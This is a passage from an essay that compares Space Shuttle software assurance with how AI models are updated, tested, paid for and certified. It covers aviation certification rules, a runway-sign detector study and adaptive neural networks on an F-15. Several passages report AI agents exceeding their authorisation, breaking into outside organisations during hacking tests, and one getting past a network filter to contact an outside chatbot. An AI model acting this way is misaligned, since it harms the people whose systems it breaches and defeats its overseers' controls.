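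A trial with a small share of users is a sensible precaution, and the Shuttle programme did something similar by sending early copies of its software to its simulators. But the people in the simulators were looking for faults, while ChatGPT's users were choosing the answers they liked, which is a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update fairly easily, in about a day, because it still had the old weights and controlled the servers. A rollback that slow would be useless for a component that failed during a landing, and it cannot undo what users have already done on the model's advice.

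OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle. Users of hosted models often face unannounced changes like this. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tried to measure them in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by giving the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They reported in their first draft that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98 to 2 percent.

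Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. They argued that the two versions mainly differed in what they guessed. When the researchers added an equal quantity of numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, which is still a large drop but very different from the first result.

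The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that would run directly fell from 52 to 10 percent, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Critics reasonably objected that this did not make GPT-4 a worse programmer. The marks hardly mattered to a person copying the code, but they would have broken a company's product if its software fed the answer straight into another program. Shuttle inspectors checked every connection between modules for small mismatches of this kind.

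### The pace of releases

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in 2026 that a model stays at the top of its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. The Shuttle's 28 months are about 17 times as long, and NASA's nine months of preparation after delivery alone are more than five times as long.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the problem. The index reflects competition among several companies, so one company's models may last longer than seven weeks. Nobody has to use the leading model, either. The maker of a medical device or an aircraft could choose a model, freeze it and spend two years testing it. If the model were open, meaning that anyone could download its weights, the maker could keep using it for decades, as NASA did with old modules of PASS.

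The developer of a hosted model decides when to withdraw it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying customers after many of them protested, and removed it again in February 2026. Anthropic promises business customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. That is enough time to adjust a writing tool, but a customer who needs NASA's nine months to test a replacement would have to stop using the product or switch before the tests were finished. In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes it possible to investigate an old failure, but the commitment does not oblige Anthropic to keep the model available.

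### Controlling changes to a model

The simplest remedy is to give each version a date. OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers dated model names that refer to fixed versions, as well as names that switch to a newer version when it comes out. A customer who chooses a dated name should not get new weights without knowing it. Other parts of the service can still change, as the faults of August 2025 showed. As a partial remedy, OpenAI began in 2023 to return a code with each response that was meant to change when the company altered the system running the model. Customers can use such a code to detect a change but not to identify it, whereas the Shuttle's contractors had both versions and could compare them.

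Before moving to a new version, a customer can run a regression suite, a fixed set of tasks that the old version could mostly do. It matters how the customer reads the result. Suppose that, out of $n$ tasks, $b$ that used to pass now fail and $c$ that used to fail now pass. The score changes by

$$\frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad\text{with a standard error of about}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

If $n=1{,}000$, $b=60$ and $c=50$, the score has fallen by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.05 points. Sixty cases that used to work now fail, but someone who looked only at the score would conclude that little had changed. If one of those 60 is a check on a drug dose, the 50 improvements don't make up for it.

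The customer should therefore rerun the 60 failures to see which are due to chance, then read them one by one. IBM's analysts did similar work, but they could match each difference in the code to an approved request. Nobody requested these 60 failures, and there may be others that the suite does not test for, since retraining can alter behaviour unrelated to the intended repair.

Regulators have a related problem in deciding when a retrained model needs new approval. If a manufacturer needs approval for every retraining, it may leave a known weakness in place for months. If it needs none, retraining can turn an approved device into a different one. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance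 for AI devices in December 2024.

In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make. It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and introduce the update, and it assesses the risks. The agency reviews the plan along with the original device. If a retrained version passes the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If the version fails, or the manufacturer wants a change outside the plan, the usual rules apply. The device's intended use has to stay the same.

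For instance, a plan for a skin-spot classifier might allow retraining with pictures from two new cameras, provided the new version finds at least 92 percent of cancers overall and no fewer than before on any listed skin type. This resembles NASA's launch-day method, in which engineers agreed on the limits long beforehand and only had to check that day's numbers against them.

The plan has to limit how many times the manufacturer can attempt the test. If an inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that independently tests 14 such versions has a 51 percent chance that at least one will pass, because $1-0.95^{14}\approx0.51$. Reusing the same test pictures also lets developers gradually learn what works on those pictures. Someone therefore has to keep a set of pictures away from the people who train the model, and record the failed attempts as well as the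 successful one.

Pre-approved plans suit a small network or a classifier with a fixed task. The developer of a general-purpose model could write one for a narrow change, such as moving the same weights to a new type of processor, and set a limit on how far the outputs may differ. A regulator would learn little from a plan to "make the model better at programming", because the developer cannot list what else will change.

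All these measures also depend on a company being willing to hold back a model that fails. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's release gate seems to have worked in this case. The company had a planned date and strong competitors, but it acted on its own tests before any customer complained. In April 2025 it had released the ChatGPT update despite its testers' doubts, and afterwards said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch. The 2026 decision is consistent with that promise, but it concerned a more serious problem, and OpenAI might well have stopped this model under its old rules too.

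This is also a single decision by OpenAI about its own product. Press reports are thin evidence of how OpenAI reached it, and they do not establish whether the company had set a limit in advance or decided after seeing the results. NASA had a fixed procedure under which every organisation that had prepared the software had to certify, before each flight, that it knew of no problem affecting safety. A Shuttle release that failed its reviews did not fly, but a company that cancels a public release can still use the model internally.

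## Cost, teams and commercial pressure

NASA could delay a Shuttle software release because it paid for the software itself and no competitor was about to release a better version. The software was expensive, although published figures for its yearly cost differ by a factor of three.

### What the software cost

In 1993 the National Research Council put the whole process of developing and assuring the Shuttle's flight software at about $100 million a year. In 1996 Fishman gave a budget of $35 million for the 260 people who looked after PASS. The two figures probably cover different work. Fishman described one contractor's group, while the council also listed the teams that wrote the backup program and the main engines' software, the operations contractor, the independent reviewers, and several NASA offices and laboratories. Fishman's figures work out to about $135,000 a year per person, and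 at that rate the other $65 million would have paid for about 480 more people. That seems plausible for the groups the council listed, but no published breakdown seems to exist.

The cost per line depends on which lines one counts:

| Yearly spending divided by | All flight software ($100 million) | PASS group ($35 million) |
|---|---|---|
| The 420,000 lines of PASS | $240 | $83 |
| PASS and its 1.4 million lines of ground software | $55 | $19 |
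| The 45,000 or so lines that an average release changed | $2,200 | $780 |

The top row gives the cost of keeping a line of code in service for a year, whether or not it was changed. The bottom row assigns the whole budget to the lines that changed, as if maintaining the rest cost nothing. Every figure in the $100 million column is too high because that money also paid for the backup and engine programs, whose lines are not included in the count.

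People often repeat that Shuttle code cost $1,000 a line. *Toyota's Expensive Software* (2014), a column on embedded programming, takes the figure from a 1995 textbook by Alan Davis, and no primary source seems to exist. Other versions differ widely. Magness (2000), in an online discussion titled *Writing better software*, recalled an IBM employee telling a class that a study for NASA had arrived at $5,000 a line. Someone may have calculated the $1,000 figure by dividing a year's spending by the number of lines changed that year, since it lies between the two figures in the bottom row, but this is a guess.

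Simmons, Marchbanks and Quick (1982), in *The Analysis of the Statistical and Historical Information Gathered During the Development*, tried to work out costs from IBM's monthly reports, but they could not follow the cost of any major function because NASA had changed the reporting categories in 1980 and again in 1981. They found that development spending was correlated with the number of change requests, and with the number of error reports from six to twelve months earlier. Errors may therefore have kept costing money for months after people found them, but Simmons and colleagues tried so many time lags that some of the correlations could be due to chance.

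Tomayko puts the cost of the original software at about $200 million, against a first estimate of $20 million, and blames the overrun on thousands of changes to the requirements. *Toyota's Expensive Software* puts commercial firmware at $20 to $40 a line and the most critical aircraft software at perhaps $80. An aircraft maker pays that $80 once, whereas NASA paid the $83 a line shown in the table every year, or about $1,250 a line over 15 years.

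### Finding a better unit

None of these prices makes sense for a neural network. At $83 a weight, the neural engine monitor's 57 weights would cost less than $5,000 a year to assure, which is under two weeks' pay for one member of the PASS group. A model with a trillion weights would cost $83 trillion, roughly two-thirds of the world's annual output. A developer can double the number of weights without giving the model anything new to do, whereas programmers added lines to PASS to make it do something.

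A price per requirement makes more sense. The PASS group spent about $875 a year for each of the 40,000 pages of specifications. A team building the airport sign detector could likewise estimate separately the cost of establishing its miss rate in fog and at night. Nobody can add up such prices for a general assistant, because it has no complete list of requirements.

One can also ask what assurance costs for each disaster it prevents. If a programme spends $C$ a year on $n$ flights, and the work lowers the risk per flight from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the answer is

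$$\frac{C}{n\,(p_0-p_1)}.$$

This calculation uses $35 million for $C$, the Shuttle's average of 4.5 flights a year, and NASA's late estimate of 1 in 4,400 for the risk from software during ascent. If $p_0$, the risk without the PASS group's work, would have been 1 in 600, each loss prevented cost about $5.4 billion, more than Fishman's $4 billion valuation of a Shuttle. If it would have been 1 in 60, each cost about $470 million. The result depends almost entirely on $p_0$, which nobody measured, because NASA never flew a version that had skipped the checks. The sign detector's developers could measure their equivalent of $p_0$ by testing an early version. For a general-purpose model, there is no agreed estimate of the risk with or without such work.

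### The price of a proof

The best-documented cost of very high assurance is that of seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's processor and memory. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code conform to a specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. At the PASS group's cost per person, the kernel and its proof together would have cost about $340 a line.

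If effort grew in proportion to size, the 11 person-years specific to seL4 would become about 530 for a program as long as PASS, or two years' work for the whole PASS group. The real figure would probably be higher, since proofs tend to get harder as more parts interact, though AI tools are starting to reduce the effort. Even so, people can estimate the price of a proof of conventional code, and a rich customer could pay it. No budget would buy the same kind of proof for a pedestrian detector, because it has no specification like the one Klein's team proved that seL4 meets.

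### What AI developers spend

AI developers could afford to spend as much as the Shuttle programme did. The $100 million of 1993 is worth roughly $230 million in today's prices. A developer that spent that much on each of eight releases a year would spend about $1.8 billion annually. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. At that rate, $1.8 billion would be about 14 percent of OpenAI's annual research and development spending.

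Developers do not disclose what they spend on assurance, and the amount would be hard to define because the tests that show whether a model is safe often also help to improve it. The nearest thing to a public commitment is OpenAI's promise, in July 2023, to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of far more capable systems. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Later that month Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to that share. On the Shuttle, about 80 of the 180 people who wrote or verified PASS in the early 1980s were verifiers.

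### The people who maintained PASS

Fishman found the PASS group in an ordinary office where most people worked from eight to five. One had worked on the software for 22 years. Ted Keller, the technical manager, agreed that the process stifled creativity, and wanted people to apply it to improving the process instead of the code. The group avoided depending on star programmers. Several people wrote, inspected and tested each piece of code, so nobody took the blame alone when an error got through. "You don't get punished for making errors," one senior member told him. People who expect punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes, and the team could not trace errors that nobody reported.

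Programmers and verifiers had separate managers and competed to find errors. The programmers started their own formal inspections so that the verifiers would have nothing left to find, and the verifiers complained that this took time away from their testing.

One programmer, Quinn Larson, left the shuttle group after seven years to automate the saws that cut wafers at a memory-chip company. Nobody there held meetings or kept records, and he felt the engineers cared more about getting software quickly than about how well it worked. He returned within eight months. This is one person's account, given on his first day back, but it suggests that the shuttle group's habits belonged to the group and that he could not take them with him.

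NASA's contracts helped keep the group together. Tomayko explains that NASA hired IBM directly for the software instead of leaving that to Rockwell, which built the vehicle. When Lockheed took over Shuttle operations in 1983, the programmers could carry on. They also worked close to NASA's engineers in Houston. On Apollo, the programmers were in Massachusetts, and a new idea sometimes took three or four weeks to get from one group to the other.

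The companies got along less well with each other. Rockwell had expected to control the software, and it argued with IBM for two years about the operating system's design. After the rendezvous routine failed on Endeavour in 1992, the National Research Council found that the organisations involved "all pointed fingers at each other". Blaming the process seems to have worked inside one group but not between companies that each had a reputation to protect.

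The group was not always stable, either. Orr points out that its years of low morale, 1993 to 1998, coincided with mergers among aerospace companies. IBM gave up the group in 1994, and by the time Fishman's article appeared it had passed to Loral and then to Lockheed Martin.

It is difficult to say whether this caused errors. Leveson writes that errors in the flight software were usually traced to temporary lapses in the process or to periods of low morale. But Fishman's count of one error in each of the last three versions dates from the middle of the bad years, and nobody found a potentially fatal error in software that had flown after 1988. The written process may have kept errors low, since checklists and records stay when people leave. The National Research Council doubted that the records were good enough and urged NASA to write down what experienced staff knew before they retired or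 moved to other programmes.

Leading AI developers lose people much faster. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of recruits at Anthropic and 67 percent at OpenAI were still there after two years. If people kept leaving at those rates, about a third of Anthropic's recruits and one in seven of OpenAI's would remain after ten years. These estimates cover every kind of job, so the people who test models may stay longer. Departures could do more harm than they did on the Shuttle, because a network's weights contain no comments explaining why somebody left out a batch of data or chose a particular objective.

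### One customer or many

NASA set the requirements, paid for the overruns, tested what it received and decided when to fly. The National Research Council expected the contractors to do good work to protect their profits and reputations, but pointed out that NASA would have to explain any failure to Congress. NASA therefore had good reason to refuse poor software, and it had engineers who could recognise it.

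A company that sells a general assistant has millions of customers, few of whom can test the product beyond their own tasks. The company decides when a model is ready, and while it waits, its customers can move to a rival. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess the risks of some new models, while testers of GPT-4 had months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The tests may be more efficient, but automating them would not shorten the time people need to think of dangers nobody has listed.

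Developers have also made their safety rules depend on what competitors do. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Both companies can argue that pausing alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead. NASA's contractors never had to consider this, because no competitor could release PASS before they did.

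The contrast is smaller for narrow components. A firm that makes a machine-learned engine monitor would sell it to a few aircraft manufacturers, who know what they need and can demand evidence. A large business can also demand some evidence for a general-purpose model, by refusing to use it for work on which it has not been tested.

The Shuttle program was also under pressure to save money. NASA planned to stop paying for independent review, which cost about 3 percent of the software budget, until the National Research Council objected. The council also heard that contractors sometimes withheld details of their methods because they considered them commercial secrets.

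### Whether money and discipline would be enough

One view is that AI developers mainly lack the will. Fishman thought the PASS group's most important practices, such as planning before coding and keeping complete records, were inexpensive and normal in every other kind of engineering. *Toyota's Expensive Software* cites research suggesting that disciplined teams can write software to the highest standard at no extra cost, excluding certification, while disorganised teams pay 70 percent more. It also compares these costs with the $1.2 billion that Toyota paid in 2014 to settle a criminal case over cars that accelerated by themselves, or about $1,200 for each of roughly a million lines of code. However, prosecutors accused Toyota of misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals, not of writing bad code, which weakens the comparison.

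According to the opposing view, a larger testing budget does not solve the problem of missing specifications. A developer who spends ten times as much on testing a general assistant will find more failures, but will still have no agreed standard for much of what the assistant does.

The first view seems right about small networks, and the second about general-purpose models. With enough money and patience, a team could run every check possible on the engine monitor and keep the same people on it for years. For a pedestrian detector, money would buy more recordings, better labels and repeated training runs, which should reduce errors. Discipline would still matter for the general assistant, since a developer that ignores known failures cannot justify much confidence.

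Some evidence of such discipline appeared in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks) for two weeks. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused riskier training for several weeks, after its own models had breached real organisations during tests.

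The companies lost time in a close race by pausing, so the pauses are better evidence than a promise. But both followed an incident, as the Shuttle's long search for errors followed the loss of Challenger, and both were far shorter than the 32 months NASA went without flying the Shuttle. They were shorter partly because a company can keep selling its existing models while training is paused. That makes it easier to stop, but a shorter pause also leaves less time to find out what else is wrong.

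OpenAI soon had to stop again. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. But the Associated Press connected the pause with incidents during the summer, in which agents had probed US government websites. If Press Trust of India's account is right, a similar failure occurred just over three weeks after the large training run resumed, and the August repairs had not covered it.

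OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves when to stop and what would count as safe enough to continue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for companies to coordinate the pace of development, presumably because a company that pauses alone may fall behind the others. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

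## Certification rules and trial cases in aviation and space

A regulator has to approve an aircraft's design, including its software, before the aircraft can be used, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves in 2026 when their models were safe enough to use. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both are still working out what evidence they would accept for a machine-learned component.

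For conventional programs, both accept a standard called DO-178C, which grades software by the worst harm its failure could cause. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, which would surely have included PASS. Level B is for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones, and E for failures with no effect on safety. A team has to meet 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C and 71 at level A. At level D it mainly tests the program against its requirements. At level C it also has to write and check low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to turn directly into code, and show that its tests execute every statement. Level A adds the stricter coverage rule that Goodloe describes. DO-178C grades software before it is written, whereas the Shuttle programme graded errors after they were found.

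### Learning assurance

A team cannot get a network to level C by following DO-178C literally, because a network has no low-level requirements and executing all its code shows very little. EASA's alternative is "learning assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the resulting model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. EASA developed the idea in two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company, and describes the second as a ten-month effort to mature it.

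Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a peak in the middle, which makes a W. For the airport sign detector, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The team writes requirements for the detector, describes its operating domain, and works out what data it needs, such as how many images of each type of sign in rain.
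2. It collects and labels the images and checks that they are accurate and represent the operating domain. It keeps some for comparing versions during development and others for the final test.
3. It trains the network.
4. It tests the trained network on the images kept for that purpose. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. It converts the network into a form that can run on the aircraft's computer.
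6. It tests the converted network on that computer, then checks the whole system against the original requirements.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel explain in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* that the middle peak lets a team test the model before the aircraft's hardware is available. The second round of tests is necessary because conversion can change the model's outputs. Suppose the aircraft's computer rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 1/127. A weight of 0.3 then becomes 38/127, or about 0.2992. Thousands of such small differences together could move an output from 0.503 to 0.498, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer report the sign.

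The hard part is showing that good results on the test images will carry over to new ones. EASA sponsored a research project on this problem. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the project's subjects as whether data are representative, how well models generalise, and how robust they are. The project assessed methods and tools for each and proposed a way to carry out the W-shaped process.

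### Where the rules stand

EASA classifies AI by its relationship to people, and these levels are separate from the grades in DO-178C. Level 0 covers automated analysis with no link to decisions. At level 1, AI assists a person. At level 2, it cooperates with a person and can act under human oversight, and at level 3 it works with little or no human intervention. A level 1 system can still be dangerous if a pilot relies on wrong advice from it.

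In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, they respond to the European Union's AI Act requirements and should maintain the current level of safety. The rules cover levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes them as a generic framework, which a second proposal will apply to particular areas of aviation. They cover supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, and unsupervised learning, in which none does. They do not yet cover generative AI, which includes language models.

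Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA (2026) released further draft technical guidance on level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments on it until 12 August. None of this is binding yet.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. That seems reasonable for a program that drafts test cases for an engineer to check. This exemption depends on the verification being complete, and it is more permissive than the Shuttle programme, which held its ground software to the same standard as flight code.

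The standard closest to a DO-178C for learned components is ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the committee's target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and nobody seems to have announced its publication.

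The first issue will cover only supervised models that stop learning before use, and only up to level C, which excludes any component that a safety assessment puts at level A or B. The committee presents this as caution about a new technology, but there is also a statistical reason for the level C limit. For large aircraft, regulators generally expect a major failure condition to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n formula, a team could demonstrate that with 300,000 hours free of such failures, which 100 systems running continuously would complete in about four months. For a hazardous failure, the usual limit is one in 10 million hours, and the same 100 systems would need 34 years. A team at level B would therefore have to rely mostly on other evidence, much of which is missing for a network.

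The committee describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. In the same presentation, it treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error. The two descriptions are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. A qualified sign detector could then miss a known share of signs, whereas a Shuttle programmer would have recorded any departure from the specification as an error.

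The United States has fewer written rules. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguished "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and proposed to proceed incrementally. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional methods. But on 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policy on any subject. Congress does not seem about to set certification rules for AI either. AVweb's *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill* reports that H.R. 7553, a bill to revise how the FAA certifies new kinds of aircraft, contains no certification provisions specific to AI. A company with a learned component would probably have to negotiate with the FAA, case by case, what evidence to provide.

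### NASA's list and the European space handbook

NASA does not certify civil aircraft, but its researchers advise the FAA. Agogino and colleagues wrote their 2024 list of evidence for that purpose. They want evidence that a component does its job correctly and that it does not contribute to a failure of the aircraft. These are separate questions, because a sign detector could read 99 percent of signs correctly and still cause an accident if one of its errors was reading "no entry" as permission to proceed.

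The list follows a component from requirements and data through training, conversion and installation, with checks at every stage. A document counts as evidence only if it comes with a statement that someone can verify. A folder of test images, for example, would qualify only with a claim such as "at least 200 of these show signs in fog". The list applies only to static networks trained offline with labelled data. It does not cover how to decide a component's criticality and, unlike DO-178C, gives no criteria for when a team has done enough.

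| Guidance | Shuttle ingredients it keeps | What it replaces | What it drops or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | Requirements, testing, control of versions | Detailed specifications, with labelled data and performance targets | Reading the learned design |
| SAE and EUROCAE's draft | Requirements, problem reports, effort matched to harm | Tracing of each line, with performance thresholds | Levels A and B, security, human factors |
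| NASA's list | Requirements, testing, tracing where it applies | Code review, with evidence about data, algorithms and performance | How much evidence is enough |

The draft standard treats problem reports very much as the Shuttle program did. A model can qualify with known problems still open, similar to how NASA's weekly board could waive an error for flight.

In November 2024, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes standards for Europe's space agencies and their suppliers, published its own handbook on machine learning. It gives guidelines for building, verifying and validating reliable learned functions. Like the aviation documents, it keeps the framework of conventional software engineering and adds work on data and training. ECSS handbooks are only advisory, however, and the requirements are in ECSS standards, which a customer such as the European Space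 Agency writes into a contract and can adapt to the mission. The customer's role is closer to NASA's with PASS than to that of a regulator approving somebody else's product. Depending on its ability and care, the customer can demand more than the handbook suggests or accept less.

These documents can do little to reproduce the Shuttle's generous budget and stable teams. Even a standard that requires a company to keep records cannot require it to retain the people who understand them.

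### A runway-sign detector at level D

Dmitriev (of the Technical University of Munich), Schumann (who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center) and Holzapfel tried to apply existing certification objectives to a neural network. Their system was hypothetical, but they built and trained the network. It finds airport signs in camera images from a taxiing aircraft, and ordinary software then reads the text.

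They considered three uses for the same network. In the first, the system reads signs aloud to a pilot who can see them anyway, so a failure would have little effect and level D is enough. The second warns the crew about a "do not enter" sign and brakes if they don't react, which makes it level C. The third steers an aircraft with no pilot and would be level B or A. The weights could be identical in all three, so nobody can assign a level to a network without knowing its use, and a general-purpose model has no single use.

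Dmitriev and colleagues wrote requirements such as recognising airport signs less than 75 metres away and finding at least 95 percent of them, though they chose the numbers arbitrarily. No public collection of airport-sign pictures existed, so they generated about 1,000 with a flight simulator, using four airports in various weather, and kept 500. They trained the network on 55 percent of these, tuned it on 15 percent and tested it on 30 percent. They also labelled about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube.

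At first the network did worse on the test pictures than on those used for tuning. The researchers traced most of the failures to having too few training pictures of some condition or to mistakes in how the simulator marked the signs' positions. They corrected these problems and retrained the network until it found more than 99 percent of the signs in the simulated and real test pictures combined.

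Level D has eleven objectives for development and verification. The researchers treated the written requirements and the training pictures together as the software's high-level requirements, and had colleagues review both. They sorted the test pictures into folders named after the requirement each group tested, so that a reviewer could spot any requirement without a test. They tested with normal pictures and with abnormal ones, such as poorly lit signs or objects that had text on them but weren't signs. They left out three objectives, which concern the software's architecture, loading it on the aircraft's computer and checking that it works there, because conventional methods already cover them. From this they concluded that a network can meet every level D objective.

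That conclusion is probably right, mostly because level D requires so little. The 99 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers shuffled the simulated pictures before dividing them into training and test sets, so the same sign, seen from slightly different positions, could appear in both. Gariel and colleagues recommended avoiding this by taking test images from different flights. There are also too few real pictures. If each counts as one trial, even a perfect score on 50 shows with 95 percent confidence only that the network misses fewer than about 6 percent of signs, while the requirement allowed 5 percent. The researchers describe their real-world test as a demonstration of the concept and would need far more pictures for a product.

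The pass marks also leave gaps. The score for normal pictures is the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs, so it doesn't count false alarms. The score for abnormal pictures does, but it accepts "nothing detected" as a correct answer even when there is a sign in the dark, so a network that never reported anything would get full marks. That network would fail the test on normal pictures, and one that invented signs everywhere would fail the test on abnormal pictures, but a network that invented extra signs only in normal pictures could pass both. This would be a nuisance in a system that reads signs aloud and a more serious problem in one that applies the brakes.

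From level C upwards, Dmitriev and colleagues identify gaps that review and testing don't fill, chiefly the verification of low-level requirements and the structural coverage of code. They were evaluating four ways to compensate:

- combining dissimilar components, so that each can have a lower grade
- measuring how much of the network the tests activate
- generating test scenarios statistically
- detecting abnormal inputs in use, by checking whether units are active outside their usual range

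The first seems the most promising because it makes the system depend less on the network, though it still requires evidence that the components won't fail together. The second depends on measures like neuron coverage, which Harel-Canada and colleagues found to be a poor guide to test quality. The other two could find real problems, but neither explains what any part of the network is for, which is what low-level requirements do for code.

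### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA had flown neural networks in a much more critical role years before any of this guidance existed. From 1999 it tested them in the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter, hoping an aircraft could learn to compensate for damage or a jammed control surface. This was a research aircraft flown by test pilots, so NASA did not need a civil certificate for it.

NASA ran the project in stages. The first networks learned on the ground and stayed fixed in flight. They supplied the numbers that describe how the aircraft responds to its controls, which engineers would otherwise take from a table. In a later series of flights, a network learned in the air, but its output did not reach the controls, so engineers could study what it would have done. NASA let a learning network influence the controls only after those flights.

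In that last version, a conventional controller calculated how the aircraft ought to respond to the pilot, and the network added corrections when the actual response differed. In simplified form, each weight $w$ changed according to the rule

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-G\left(e\,b+L\,|e|\,w\right),$$

where $e$ is the difference between the intended and actual response, $b$ is the input that the weight multiplies, and $G$ sets the speed of learning. The term with $L$ pulls the weight back towards zero. If $b$ always stays between −1 and 1, a weight that starts between $-1/L$ and $1/L$ can never leave that range, because at either edge the pull towards zero is at least as strong as the push outwards.

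This guarantee covers a network that is still learning, and it holds for every possible flight. Engineers proved related results about the size of the error, under assumptions about the aircraft. But a bounded weight does not ensure that an aircraft is safe or pleasant to fly, so they also relied on simulation, including tests with flight hardware. Schumann, later a co-author of the runway-sign study, helped develop a tool that estimated the uncertainty of the network's output during operation. In flight, limits on the network's commands and a return to conventional control protected the pilot.

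For one test, the flight computers held one of the F-15's horizontal tail surfaces still, as if it had jammed, while pilots tried to fly in formation with another aircraft. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, the up-and-down motion of the nose. But it made roll harder to control, and pilots tended to get into oscillations, in which each correction causes a movement that the pilot then has to correct.

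A second test simulated a failure that made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth reported in 2008 that adaptation improved the stability margins and kept the aircraft closer to its intended response. But the weights kept changing as the pilot continued to manoeuvre. This can happen because, under the rule above, a weight stops changing only when the error is zero or the two terms cancel, and each new manoeuvre brings new errors and inputs.

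This is a serious problem for certification. The network's weights change during flight, so two aircraft with the same software would have different weights after a week. A test result would apply to the learning rule and its limits rather than to any particular set of weights. The F-15 results help explain why the draft standard and NASA's list both begin with networks that have stopped learning. They do not prove that a network that keeps learning in flight could never be good enough, and later designs may settle down better.

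### Approvals so far

There seems to be no public record of an approved learned component that has both a safety-related role in flight and a published DO-178C grade. EASA's September 2026 paper describes AI assistance for pilots and air traffic controllers as an area people are exploring, and names no approved product. However, a policy paper might not mention individual approvals, and a component could also have entered service at level E, for which DO-178C sets no objectives.

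Spacecraft have used machine-learned components for tasks where a mistake loses only data. Φ-sat-1, a small satellite that the European Space Agency launched in 2020, used a neural network to recognise cloudy pictures so that it would not waste transmission time on them. Scientists lost a picture if the network mistook a clear one for a cloudy one.

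## Surrounding a learned component with conventional software

A mistake by the network on Φ-sat-1 did not endanger the satellite. Some engineers want to design similar protection into aircraft and cars by surrounding the learned component with conventional software that keeps its mistakes from causing harm. They would assure only the conventional software to something like the Shuttle's standard. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a slide deck from an avionics maker, accepts that nobody can trace a network's code to requirements. The architecture it describes is meant to keep any unexpected behavior by the network from affecting safety.

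The conventional software can take control from the learned component during operation, or check the component's output before anyone uses it.

### The Simplex arrangement

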